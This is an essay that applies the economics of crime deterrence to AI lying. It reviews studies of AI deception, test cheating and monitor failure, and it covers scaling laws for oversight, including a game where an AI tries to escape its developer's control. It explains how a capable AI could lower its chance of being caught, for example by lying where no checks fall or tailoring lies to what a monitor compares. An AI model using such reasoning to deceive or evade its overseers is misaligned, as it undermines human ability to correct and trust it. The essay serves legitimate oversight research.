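# How the chance of catching an AI's lies changes as AI systems outgrow their overseers

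## Why the chance of being caught matters to an AI that could lie

An AI system lies when it says something it believes is false. Developers and users look for lies by having people grade the AI's answers, having a second AI read its work, or using a detector to score its statements or internal state. The person or system doing the checking is called the overseer. Oversight can discourage lies as well as uncover them, because an AI that weighs risks and benefits has reason to stay honest if a lie is likely enough to bring a penalty.

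The risk of being caught gives an AI a reason to be honest, but how strong that reason is depends on the overseer. When an AI becomes more capable than the people and tools that check it, a difference known as the capability gap, the chance of catching a given lie may fall, which would weaken the incentive to be honest. The chance may instead hold up, since overseers improve too and can use AI to help them. Only measurement can settle which happens. The effect on incentives in either case can be calculated, as economists did long ago for crime.

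### The break-even calculation

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the standard version of this argument in 1968. His article, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. To work out the expected utility, the offender weights each outcome by its probability. The outcomes are the proceeds minus the punishment if convicted, and the full proceeds if not. Raising either the probability of conviction or the punishment makes the offence less attractive. Becker's offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but different benefits and costs, so the model applies easily to any agent whose choices respond to consequences, without a theory of guilt or fear.

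For a lie, write p for the detection probability, the chance that the overseer catches it. Let B be the AI's gain if the lie passes and F its loss if the overseer catches the lie, both measured against what honesty would have brought. Lying pays when

(1 − p)B > pF.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. The two sides are equal when p = B/(B + F), the break-even detection probability. Lying is better for the AI than honesty only when p is below this value.

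Suppose an AI gains 10 from a successful lie and loses 90 from a failed one. Lying breaks even when the chance of being caught is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. If the overseer catches one lie in five, the AI's average gain from a lie is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so it does better to tell the truth. If the overseer catches only one in twenty, the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5, and the same AI with the same goals does better to lie.

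The gain from lying might be a higher score from a grader, or the freedom to continue a plan that the overseer would have stopped. The loss from being caught might be a lower score, retraining or withdrawal from use. The same inequality applies even if the AI never weighs the two itself, because training that reinforces whatever scores well will favour lies wherever they score better on average than honesty.

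In Becker's model, an offender keeps the proceeds even after a conviction, whereas a liar usually loses the benefit of a lie once someone exposes it. In *ECO/CPO-DAG*, Cochinescu (2026) derives a deterrence rule for firms that sign false supply-chain records and assumes that an exposed firm forfeits its gain g, so the penalty must exceed g(1 − p)/p. If the liar keeps the gain, the penalty must exceed g/p. With a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of detection, the thresholds are 190 and 200, so the choice of assumption hardly matters when detection is rare.

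### What p consists of

"Caught" in the formula has to mean found and penalised, and several things must go right for the overseer before that happens. Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, describe the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities: arrest given a crime, charge given an arrest, conviction given a charge, and so on. For an AI's statements, three factors are enough:

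p = (share of statements checked) × (chance that a check finds the lie) × (chance that a finding leads to a penalty).

Suppose the overseer checks half of all statements, detects 40% of the lies among those it checks, and penalises 90% of the lies it detects. The chance p that a lie is penalised is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18%, well above the 10% break-even point in the example. If the AI becomes more capable and the overseer detects only 10% of the lies it checks, p falls to 4.5% and the AI does better on average by lying. Even if the overseer then checked every statement and penalised every lie it detected, p would rise only to 10%, where the AI does equally well on average by lying or being honest.

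A capability gap mainly affects the chance that a check finds the lie, because budgets largely determine how much the overseer checks and policy determines what follows a finding. That chance depends on the overseer's skill relative to the AI's, and researchers who study oversight as a game estimate it from the difference in Elo score, a rating of playing strength. Extra overseers can raise it. If h independent observers each have at least a chance q of noticing, Cochinescu's formula gives a chance of at least 1 − (1 − q)^h that one or more will notice, so ten observers at 10% each reach 65%. Ten copies of one model would probably miss the same lies, though, and no number of observers helps when q is zero. Cochinescu concedes that this happens when a firm lies consistently, because his system looks for contradictions between the firm's own records. A more capable AI should find it easier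 to keep its lies consistent.

The gap can also affect the first factor. Some offenders are better than others at avoiding detection, and offenders choose their targets. In the model of Nagin and colleagues, they pass over any target where the risk of arrest is too high, as burglars prefer houses with a concealed way in. The share of committed crimes that police solve is therefore a poor guide to how well police deter crime. Similarly, a detector's success rate on a test set of lies may be a poor guide to how well it would catch an AI's own lies, because someone else picked the test lies, and an AI that can guess which statements nobody will check can lie in those.

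### False alarms

So far the overseer has made only one kind of mistake, missing a lie. Real overseers also penalise honest statements. Let the true positive rate t be the share of lies that the overseer flags and the false positive rate f the share of honest statements that it wrongly flags, and suppose that every flag brings the penalty. Honesty now has an expected cost of fF. A lie brings (1 − t)B − tF. Lying therefore pays when

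(1 − t)B > (t − f)F.

The penalty deters lying only through the difference between t, the share of lies flagged, and f, the share of honest statements flagged. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) make the same point about courts in *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of enforcement. Convicting the innocent weakens deterrence, as acquitting the guilty does, because it narrows the gap between what offenders and law-abiding people can expect. Suppose, as before, that the benefit B is 10 and the penalty F is 90, and that the detector flags 30% of lies. The expected gain from lying is then 7. If the detector never flags an honest statement, lying adds 27 to the expected penalty, so honesty is clearly the better choice. At a false positive rate of 20% the added penalty falls to 9, which is still enough to deter. At 25% it is 4.5, and lying pays. When f equals t, lying adds nothing to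 the expected penalty, so no penalty of any size deters.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found this limit in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings. They counted invented product features, which were not necessarily lies, since they did not establish what the models believed. The platform saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. A flat penalty on complaints that was strong enough to deter invention cost honest sellers 9% of their sales. Ignoring complaints below a threshold removed that loss but let a calculating seller invent just enough to stay under the threshold. Deterrence broke down as the complaint rate of misled customers approached that of satisfied ones.

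False alarms are a second problem when lies are rare, because they can outnumber the lies caught. If 1% of 10,000 statements are lies, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the 100 lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest statements. A little over half of its 189 flags are wrong.

The share of a lie detector's flags that fall on honest work depends on how common cheating is. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave AI coding agents tasks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass on those tasks was a cheat (though not necessarily a lie, since an agent can cheat and admit it). A language model acting as judge flagged all 55 cheats and 5 of 202 honest passes, so only 5 of its 60 flags fell on honest work. If cheats made up 1% of all passes and the judge flagged at the same rates, about 70% of its flags would fall on honest work. These figures may overstate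 the judge's errors, because the five honest runs did contain something odd, such as code bent to fit a faulty test.

An overseer who knows that half of all flags are wrong will hesitate to penalise an AI on a flag alone. The overseer can investigate further, which takes time, or require a higher score before flagging, which lets more lies through. Either way, the chance of being caught, p, may be well below the detector's reported true positive rate.

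### Do AI systems respond to penalties?

The calculation assumes that penalties affect the AI's behaviour and that the AI acts on its own estimate of p, but either assumption could be wrong.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested the first assumption in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. Each agent took one turn per game hour and could talk, work, vote or commit a crime (punching, intimidation, theft or arson). In one experiment, victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. In half the runs, the chance of proving a report was based on Australian crime statistics. In the other half, a signed record of every action proved any true report.

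One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, typically on its next turn, with a median gap of one game hour. Seven of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended.

This result does not clearly refute Becker, because the expected gain from crime still exceeded the expected penalty. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation, the most common crime, gained 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 without it. An agent weighing gains against penalties would also have kept committing crimes. An earlier experiment gives better evidence of indifference, because switching off the effects of influence did not clearly change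 the amount of crime. Anchor's profile also included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict. For such an agent, F is zero or negative, and no value of p will deter it.

The other nine agents behaved more as the formula predicts, committing 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. But they had also read in their prompts that proof was certain, so the announcement itself may have caused the drop. The experiment used one model and five runs per condition, and the crimes were not lies. The researchers also had a stake in the result because they had designed the record system being tested.

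Other experiments suggest that the response varies by model. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of AI agents in games with a hierarchy, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was fully visible and deceived 2% to 4% of the time when it was anonymous. Qwen deceived about 21% of the time in both conditions. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), Qi, Zhang and colleagues had seven models fill in records from given facts and counted the records that misstated them. Adding a threat of consequences increased false reporting in 6 of 35 combinations of model and scenario, reduced it in 4 and left 25 unchanged. False reports were already rare in that part of the experiment, so a threat could not reduce them much.

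Yang and colleagues found that models often failed to act on a penalty they had been told about. When told in the prompt that invented features would reduce reputation and sales, the models often reasoned about correcting themselves, yet about half of the features they added were still invented. An actual fall in reputation had almost no effect by itself. When the fall was followed by a short note prompting the model to reconsider whatever might have caused it, the share of added features that were invented dropped to between 6% and 31%, depending on the model.

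The second assumption is that the AI knows how likely it is to be caught. Polinsky and Shavell stress that people respond to the probability of punishment they perceive, which can differ from the true one for a long time. An AI that underestimates its chance of being caught will lie when the expected penalty outweighs the gain, and one that overestimates it will stay honest when it could get away with lying. An overseer can in principle deter lies by seeming more vigilant than it is, but a more capable AI is likely to be better at judging whether anyone is checking.

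Ghosh's experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a model changes its behavior because it expects to be caught. Without any notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. This fell to 8 when an added sentence said that an AI would review the session, and to 6 when the sentence promised human review or said "This session is recorded." Deterrence could explain these drops, but a plain instruction not to special-case the tests, which mentioned no observer, cut the number to 1. Ghosh then offered the model a second workspace, falsely described as unrecorded, and none of the remaining cheating took place there. A model that cheated less only because it expected detection should have cheated in the second workspace, so the notices may have worked partly by reminding the model of a rule.

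Other evidence on whether the chance of being caught affects models' honesty is mixed. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely changed how often they disclosed a hint they had seen (21.8% of trials, against 20.7% when they were not told). Failing to volunteer information is milder than lying, however. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, models given an inducement to deceive did so in 37.2% of software engineering cases and in more than 70% of cases in medicine, law and finance. The difference may arise because tests can expose false claims about code, but the fields also differ in many other ways.

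### Why larger penalties cannot always make up for a small p

If only the product pF mattered, an overseer with a weak detector could compensate by threatening a larger punishment. Becker concluded that for risk-neutral offenders, who care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is an enormous punishment with a probability near zero, because police and courts are expensive. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine imposed 25% of the time and a $10,000 fine imposed 10% of the time both come to $1,000 on average. To deter a lie that gains the AI 10 if it isn't caught, the loss F must exceed 90 when p is 10%, 990 when p is 1%, and 9,990 when p is 0.1%.

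Penalties are limited, however. Nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, and an overseer that has already threatened to shut an AI down for good can threaten little more. If the largest possible loss is M, the chance of being caught, p, must stay above B/(B + M) to deter a lie, whatever penalty the overseer announces. A more capable AI may also be able to gain more from a lie, which would raise B. If a successful lie would put the AI beyond the overseer's control, it would also remove the threat of later penalties.

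False alarms make severe penalties a problem even below the ceiling. With F at 9,990 and a false positive rate of 1%, each honest statement carries an expected loss of about 100, ten times what the lie could gain. An AI that responds to penalties would then have reason to say as little as possible. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people likewise avoid useful activities, or take excessive precautions, for fear of a mistaken conviction.

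Punishing every offence with the same harsh penalty also removes what economists call marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose the lesser offence. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence risks no further punishment by killing the witness, and the same is true of an AI that faces the maximum penalty for a small lie and tells a large one to cover it up.

Nagin and colleagues conclude that the certainty of arrest deters people from crime more effectively than the severity of punishment. Becker's model can account for this if offenders like risk, because such people respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage change in its severity. An AI may not have the same attitude to risk, or any stable one.

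Weak detection also limits the penalty an enforcer can impose on those who confess. Polinsky and Shavell show that an enforcer can induce offenders to report themselves by setting their penalty slightly below the expected penalty pF, where p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty if caught. If F is 90, that reduced penalty is just under 18 when p is 20%, but just under 0.9 when p is 1%.

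The alternative is to raise p itself, which costs resources. Becker's list of technologies that make enforcement cheaper includes fingerprinting, wiretapping and lie detection.

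## Four games that measure detection against the capability gap

An overseer who wants to keep p above the break-even point needs to know how fast p falls as the AI's capability lead grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. They used the results to estimate how an overseer's chance of winning depends on how much more capable its opponent is.

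In every game, one model plays the overseer, another plays an adversary, and one of the two wins. The researchers call the overseer the Guard and the adversary Houdini. Every model plays both roles against the others, so the results form a square table called the win-rate matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of games that model i won as overseer against model j as adversary.

An overseer's win is only roughly equivalent to catching a lie. In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit, the adversary has good reason to lie. In Debate, it may argue for a wrong answer without knowing it is wrong. In the other two games, Backdoor Code and Wargames, the adversary wins by getting away with an action and may not need to say anything false.

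### From win rates to a formula for p

The researchers reduced the matrix to Elo scores. The Elo system comes from chess and gives each player a number, such that the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. In each game a model gets two scores, one for its play as overseer and one for its play as adversary. If D is the adversary's score minus the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

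p = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

When the scores are equal, D is zero and p is 50%. Each 400 points the AI gains over the overseer multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are arbitrary conventions from chess. The researchers chose the scores that most closely reproduced the win rates in the matrix.

These scores measure skill at one game. To measure general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They assumed that skill at a game depends on general rating in three phases. Below a certain rating, a model cannot play the game properly, and a small improvement makes no difference. Above that threshold, skill rises in a straight line, whose slope is the number of points of skill gained per point of general rating. Above a second threshold, the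 model already plays as well as the game allows, so its skill stops rising.

One test was a counting game in which two players count upwards together, each adding between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that series, and eventually 21, whatever the opponent does. A model that has found this rule cannot get any better at the game. When the researchers asked models to write programs that play it, the scores followed a pattern of a flat stretch, a rise and a second flat stretch, though the weaker models fit this pattern less closely.

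The rising stretch is where the capability gap matters. Suppose that the adversary's general rating is higher than the overseer's by Δ points. The adversary's lead in the game is then

D = A + mΔ,

where m is the slope of the adversary's line and A is the lead that an adversary with the same general rating as the overseer would have. A can be negative, if the game favours overseers.

Each extra point of gap in general rating therefore raises D by m points. If the gap stays the same while both models improve, only A changes. A falls when overseers gain more skill from each point of general rating than adversaries do, and rises when they gain less. So p can fall because the gap widens or because A rises, and a game may be exposed to only one of these.

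### The slopes in the four games

In Mafia, five villagers play the overseer's part and a sixth player is secretly the Mafia. Each night the Mafia player removes a villager, and each day the remaining players discuss whom they suspect and vote one player out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, who wins by surviving until only one villager is left. Skill in both roles rose roughly linearly with general rating, but it rose faster for the villagers, so extra capability helped more with detecting deception than with practising it.

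In Debate, the adversary model supplies two debaters, who argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' scores rose with general rating, while debaters' scores stayed level. Engels and colleagues had expected this, since more persuasive debaters strengthen the case for the right answer as well as the wrong one. Judges improved similarly on two other sets, one about long passages of text and one about logic. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, neither role's scores changed much. The game assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but capable ones might instead cooperate to mislead the judge.

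In Backdoor Code, the adversary tries to hide a fault in a computer program, and the overseer inspects the code. Overseers begin with an advantage. Even the strongest adversaries succeeded in little more than half of their attempts against the weakest overseers. But the adversaries' scores rose steeply with their general rating, while the overseers' scores barely rose with theirs.

Stronger adversaries won more often because more of their attempts worked. An attempt counts only if the altered program behaves as the adversary intended, and among attempts that met this condition, those of stronger adversaries were no better at escaping notice. The slope is therefore not evidence that detection became harder, even though at face value it is the worst of the four results for oversight. The detection rate among working attempts matters more than the slope for the question of how p changes with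 capability.

Wargames simulates a struggle between an adversary, an AI trying to escape its developer's control, and an overseer trying to monitor and contain it. A third model narrates events and decides the outcome. Each pair of models played 50 times. Overseers' scores rose with their general rating, while adversaries' scores stayed mostly level, perhaps because strong and weak adversaries used similar strategies. Rule changes meant to give stronger adversaries more scope had little effect.

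| Game | Overseer's slope | Adversary's slope | p when the gap widens | p when both improve and the gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steeper | Rising, but shallower | Falls | Rises |
| Debate | Rising | Near zero | Changes little | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep | Falls | Falls |
| Wargames | Rising | Near zero | Changes little | Rises |

The last two columns follow from the formula for D. In Mafia, villagers do better if all models improve together but worse if only the Mafia player improves. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight around tasks in which overseers start ahead and gain a lot from extra capability while adversaries gain little.

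### The penalty that a given lead requires

Engels and colleagues report win rates but do not discuss penalties. Putting their formula into the break-even condition goes beyond their work and assumes that whenever the overseer wins, it has caught and penalised a lie.

By that condition, honesty pays as long as the ratio of the penalty to the gain, F/B, is at least (1 − p)/p. Under the Elo formula (1 − p)/p is simply 10^(D/400). Honesty therefore pays while

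D ≤ 400 log₁₀(F/B).

| Adversary's lead D | Chance p of being caught | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain | The same, if the overseer also penalises 5% of honest statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 24% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 9% | 10 | 22 |
| 800 | 1% | 100 | No penalty is enough |

With the earlier figures of 10 for the gain and 90 for the loss, the penalty deters the AI until its lead reaches about 380 points. Doubling the penalty raises that limit by only 120 points, and raising it by 400 points requires a penalty ten times as large. An overseer whose harshest possible penalty is M cannot deter an AI whose lead exceeds 400 log₁₀(M/B).

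False alarms mean the limit is reached at a smaller lead. An overseer that penalises 5% of honest statements cannot deter lying at all once p also falls to 5%, which happens at a lead of about 510 points.

D is the lead in the particular game, which can be much smaller or larger than the gap in general rating. A 400-point gap in general rating adds 200 points to D where the adversary's slope is one half, and nothing where the slope is zero.

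The table also gives the chance of catching a single lie, and most AI systems would have the opportunity to tell more than one. If the checks are independent, an AI with a 400-point lead that lies ten times has a 61% chance of being caught at least once. Repetition helps the overseer in that case, but it helps the AI when a single failure of oversight is irreversible. Engels and colleagues point out that control then has a half-life. If each check has a 10% chance of failing and permanently ending control, the chance that control survives drops below one half by the seventh check.

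### Overseeing in stages

An overseer much weaker than the AI may do better to work through intermediate models. It first checks a model only slightly stronger than itself. If that goes well, the checked model oversees a still stronger one, and so on up to the AI in question. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Dividing the work into n equal stages reduces the gap at each stage from Δ to Δ/n. The price is that every stage has to succeed, since a bad model that slips through becomes the next overseer. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If skill rises one for one with general rating in both roles, the adversary leads by A + Δ/n at every stage, and the chain succeeds with probability

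[1/(1 + 10^((A + Δ/n)/400))]ⁿ.

In one of the paper's examples, the general gap is 500 points and A is −200, so adversaries are 200 points weaker at the game than overseers with the same general rating. In a single check, the adversary leads by 300 points and the overseer succeeds 15% of the time. With two stages, the adversary leads by only 50 points at each. Each stage succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, each succeeds 55% of the time, and all three succeed 16% of the time. Two stages are best, but they improve on a single check by only about three percentage points.

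Staging helps much more when overseers have a big advantage over an equally capable AI. The researchers calculated that, for some combinations of gap and advantage, it raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. As the overseers' advantage grows, the best number of stages approaches one for every 174 points of the gap in general capability.

Staging multiplies an advantage that overseers already have, but it cannot create one. Without that advantage, extra stages lower the overseers' chance of success. Suppose A is zero, and write x for 10^(Δ/400n). A single check succeeds with probability 1/(1 + xⁿ), and a chain of n stages succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x)ⁿ. The chain's probability is always lower, because (1 + x)ⁿ expands to 1 + xⁿ plus other positive terms.

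For each of the four games, the researchers calculated the best number of stages against an AI 400 points above the first overseer in general rating. With that number, the chain would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates fall against stronger AI systems. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the overseers' slope is steeper, the best number of stages rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two stages are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, adversaries have overtaken overseers of equal general rating, and a single check is best.

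The adversary's slope in Wargames is close to zero, so the figure for that game is probably due more to the game favouring the adversary from the start than to the capability gap.

Debate's 51.7% detection rate is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. If the judge is equally accurate with honest and dishonest debaters, it rules against a dishonest debater 51.7% of the time and against an honest one 48.3% of the time. By the false-alarm condition, if the loser is always penalized, the penalty must then be about 14 times the gain to deter lying. If the judge had the same detection rate but never ruled against an honest debater, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain would be enough.

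### Weak points in the estimates

All four of these success rates are extrapolations. The models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so the widest gap in the experiments was 274 points, but the calculation extends the fitted lines to 400 points and beyond without flattening them. The researchers also ran only single games and multiplied the fitted chances, rather than testing a chain of overseers. In a real chain, a failure at one stage could make failures at later stages more likely.

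A straight line is almost certainly wrong for Backdoor Code in the long run. Adversaries improved by producing more attempts that worked, and that improvement has to stop once nearly all their attempts work. If they still can't hide a working attempt any better, p will level off at the share of working attempts the overseer catches. The extrapolation to 10.0% does not include this floor.

The Mafia figure is also suspect. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the games other than Debate, but this appears to be wrong for Mafia. If the group removed one player at random each day, it would catch the single culprit 38% of the time when play opens with a day and 47% when it opens with a night. The predicted 13.5% is far below both. A brilliant Mafia player could conceivably talk the villagers into voting worse than chance, but villagers who knew this could stop listening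 and draw lots. Overseers of a persuasive AI can likewise pick statements to verify at random and ignore what the AI tells them about where to look.

The adversaries deceived because a prompt told them to play a part, so the results cannot show whether an AI would lie for reasons of its own. The results may also understate how well a model would deceive after being trained to do so. Many of the models were proprietary, so it was not possible to train them all to deceive. A further limitation of Wargames is that describing a plausible plan is much easier than carrying one out. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames.

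Chat ratings are also a doubtful measure of capability, because they record which answers people prefer, and people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. The strongest player was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the slopes could be quite different for current models.

Most of these objections don't affect the penalty table. Any chance of detection corresponds to some value of D, so the table's arithmetic would hold for any overseer that produced no false alarms. The experiments had to establish how fast D grows with general capability, but there is little evidence about that rate.

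### A car sale between unequal models

Negotiation is a more lifelike test, in which someone has to act on the detection. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one language model sell a used Nissan to another. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and its prompt told it to keep the fault secret. The buyer knew only the mileage, the asking price of $12,600 and a published valuation. In some conditions, a third model with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) monitored the seller's private reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer whenever it found concealment. Each pairing negotiated 100 times. The researchers count withholding the fault as deception, a broader category than lying.

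The monitor flagged the smallest seller most. With a 2-billion-parameter buyer, it raised 179 alerts about a seller of the same size and 108 about a seller with 235 billion parameters. The larger seller may have deceived less or hidden its deception better. Coffey and colleagues suspect it hid its deception better, because long and intricate reasoning may overwhelm a small monitor.

The researchers' own check of the alerts shows that most of the apparent gap came instead from false alarms, which the small seller set off by getting confused about its role. They read 20 alerts for each seller and judged 65% of them correct for the small seller and 90% for the large one. At those rates, the monitor raised about 116 correct alerts against the small seller and 97 against the large one.

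Nobody counted the concealment that the monitor missed, so the experiment cannot show how p changed with the seller's size. The monitor may have missed a lot of it. When two 235-billion-parameter models negotiated, the monitor raised 83 alerts in 100 negotiations, so at least 17 negotiations passed without an alert, although every seller had orders to hide the fault. Some of those negotiations may have ended before the fault came up.

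The alerts changed how buyers behaved. A 27-billion-parameter buyer facing the largest Qwen seller walked away from 8% of negotiations without a monitor and 41% with one. Losing a sale penalizes the seller, so detection had a real consequence. The smallest buyer was much worse at imposing this penalty. Facing the same seller, it walked away less than half the time even with the monitor. Many of the deals buyers struck after a warning were still well above a fair price.

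When the weaker party has to decide for itself what to do about a warning, a capable opponent can persuade it not to act. The chance that a finding leads to a penalty, one of the three factors that make up p, therefore also falls as the capability gap grows. A fixed rule set in advance, such as ending the negotiation at the first alert, would prevent this, but the overseer would then have to act on every false alarm.

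In another condition, the researchers told the seller about the monitor. The 27-billion-parameter buyer then walked away 56% of the time instead of 41%, and some sellers gave up and admitted the fault. Alerts rose from 103 to 109, a difference too small to be meaningful, so the warning did not noticeably deter concealment. But these sellers had been instructed to conceal the fault, so a warning was unlikely to deter them much. The study also covers only one scenario.

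Coffey and colleagues worry about what they call the supervision paradox. If only a monitor stronger than the AI can catch it, the strongest AI systems will have no adequate monitor.

### Monitors that do not know what to compare

Detection can fail for reasons other than the monitor's lack of capability. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine language models at spotting leaks by an assistant that serves many customers. The assistant answers requests for personal details, such as a delivery address, and sometimes gives out a detail that belongs to someone else. The monitor reads each exchange and decides whether to block it. A leak is not a lie, but the task lets researchers calculate the best any monitor could do and compare that with how well real monitors did.

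The calculation rests on the total variation distance, written TV, between innocent and leaky exchanges. It is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of innocent exchanges it passes, can be at most

½ + ½TV.

If the leaked address looks just like one the customer might have, TV is 0 and accuracy is limited to 50%. More capability doesn't help, because the exchange contains no evidence either way. If the assistant gives the customer's delivery address as "O+", a blood type, TV is 1 and perfect accuracy is possible. A 20-line program achieved this by checking whether the value belongs to the right category.

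The language models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9% in the case where perfect accuracy was possible. The best reached 70%. Several of the most capable models were among the least accurate because they gave much the same verdict whatever they read.

Xu found no clear link between a model's capability and its shortfall. Across nine models, the rank correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. With so few models, a rough calculation suggests the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. Xu had earlier claimed that the shortfall was independent of capability, but withdrew the claim after further tests.

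Better evidence comes from changing the instructions. Xu added one sentence asking whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. Average accuracy among the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the distance to a perfect score. The models could already detect the mismatch but had not been checking for it. The added sentence made no difference when the exchange contained no evidence, as the theory requires.

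To detect a leak that one exchange cannot reveal, the monitor must compare the exchange with something else, such as a stored copy of the correct value or a second run. In the second run, the overseer repeats the request after changing only the other customer's data. If the answer changes, the assistant is leaking.

| What the monitor has | Accuracy without a comparison rule | Accuracy with a comparison rule |
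|---|---|---|
| One exchange only | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagines a second run) |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Evidence alone helped monitors only a little, and a rule alone didn't help them at all. When monitors tried to imagine the second run, they predicted its answer correctly 1.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four possible values. They mostly repeated the value they had already seen.

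Xu also tried the method on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which is closer to lying. The second run reverses the user's stated opinion, which leads a sycophantic assistant, but not an honest one, to change its verdict. Monitors that saw a single exchange again scored at chance. With a second run and a rule, they averaged 83.9%, ranging from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 100%. GPT-4o scored 89% with the rule and 99% without it, so an overseer would have to test each monitor on each kind of deception.

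These results limit how much we can infer about p from an Elo score. The formula makes detection depend only on the difference in skill, but a monitor with no evidence does no better than chance however skilled it is, and a weak monitor with the right evidence and a clear rule can be perfectly accurate. An overseer that is falling behind can therefore spend money on evidence instead of a stronger monitor. When the assistant varied its wording from run to run, comparing the stated value across two runs gave 88.4% accuracy, and comparing it across four runs gave 99.3%.

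But Xu's assistant was not trying to avoid detection. A system that was trying could behave well during the second run if it recognised it as a test, or leak somewhere the rule does not cover. When details leaked in a passing remark, monitors that compared only the requested field caught 1.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 0.9% of innocent exchanges. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% but flagged 75.7% of innocent exchanges, because honest answers also vary from run to run. Deterring a liar that knew which field the monitor compares would take a penalty of about 200 times the gain, if it faced the detection rates of the monitors that compared only that field.

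## Economic models of liars who are hard to catch

A liar that knows what its monitor checks can lower its chance of being caught. Offenders in Becker's model cannot do this, because they take the probability of conviction as given. In later models, that probability depends on the offender, either because some people are harder to catch or because offenders put effort into hiding. Other models are specifically about lying, and in one of them a better lie detector makes the speaker lie more.

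### Offenders who differ in skill

Bebchuk and Kaplow's *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* (a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1993) reconsiders Becker's advice to combine enormous penalties with rare checks. The advice holds if everyone is equally easy to catch. But if some people are harder to catch than others, and the authorities learn how hard only after an arrest or never, the best penalty may be below the maximum.

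Suppose two AI systems would each gain 10 from a lie, and the overseer catches 20% of the weaker system's lies and 2% of the stronger system's. By the break-even formula, deterring the weaker system requires a loss of 40, and deterring the stronger one requires a loss of 490. If both systems face the same penalty, 40 is too small to deter the stronger system, while 490 is about twelve times what the weaker one requires and makes every false alarm very harmful.

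One remedy is to punish people more severely the better they are at evading detection. In *Optimal sanctions and endogeneity of differences in detection probabilities*, Friehe (2008) attributes this recommendation to Bebchuk and Kaplow, but finds that it may reverse when people acquire the skill through education and overlook some of education's benefits, presumably because the higher penalty discourages them from learning. For AI, a simpler obstacle is that an overseer can impose only limited penalties.

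### Offenders who pay to hide

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend resources on reducing their chance of being caught and fined, and found that the highest possible fine is then not always best. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, write out a version of the model. The detection probability p(e, x) rises with the enforcer's effort e and falls with the offender's avoidance effort x, with diminishing returns to both. Having decided to offend, the offender chooses x to minimise

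p(e, x)F + x,

the expected penalty plus the cost of hiding. A larger F makes any given reduction in p more valuable, so the offender hides more. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, a law review article on obstruction of justice and perjury, calls this the detection avoidance principle. A longer sentence for fraud deters some fraud and makes the remaining fraudsters work harder at concealment.

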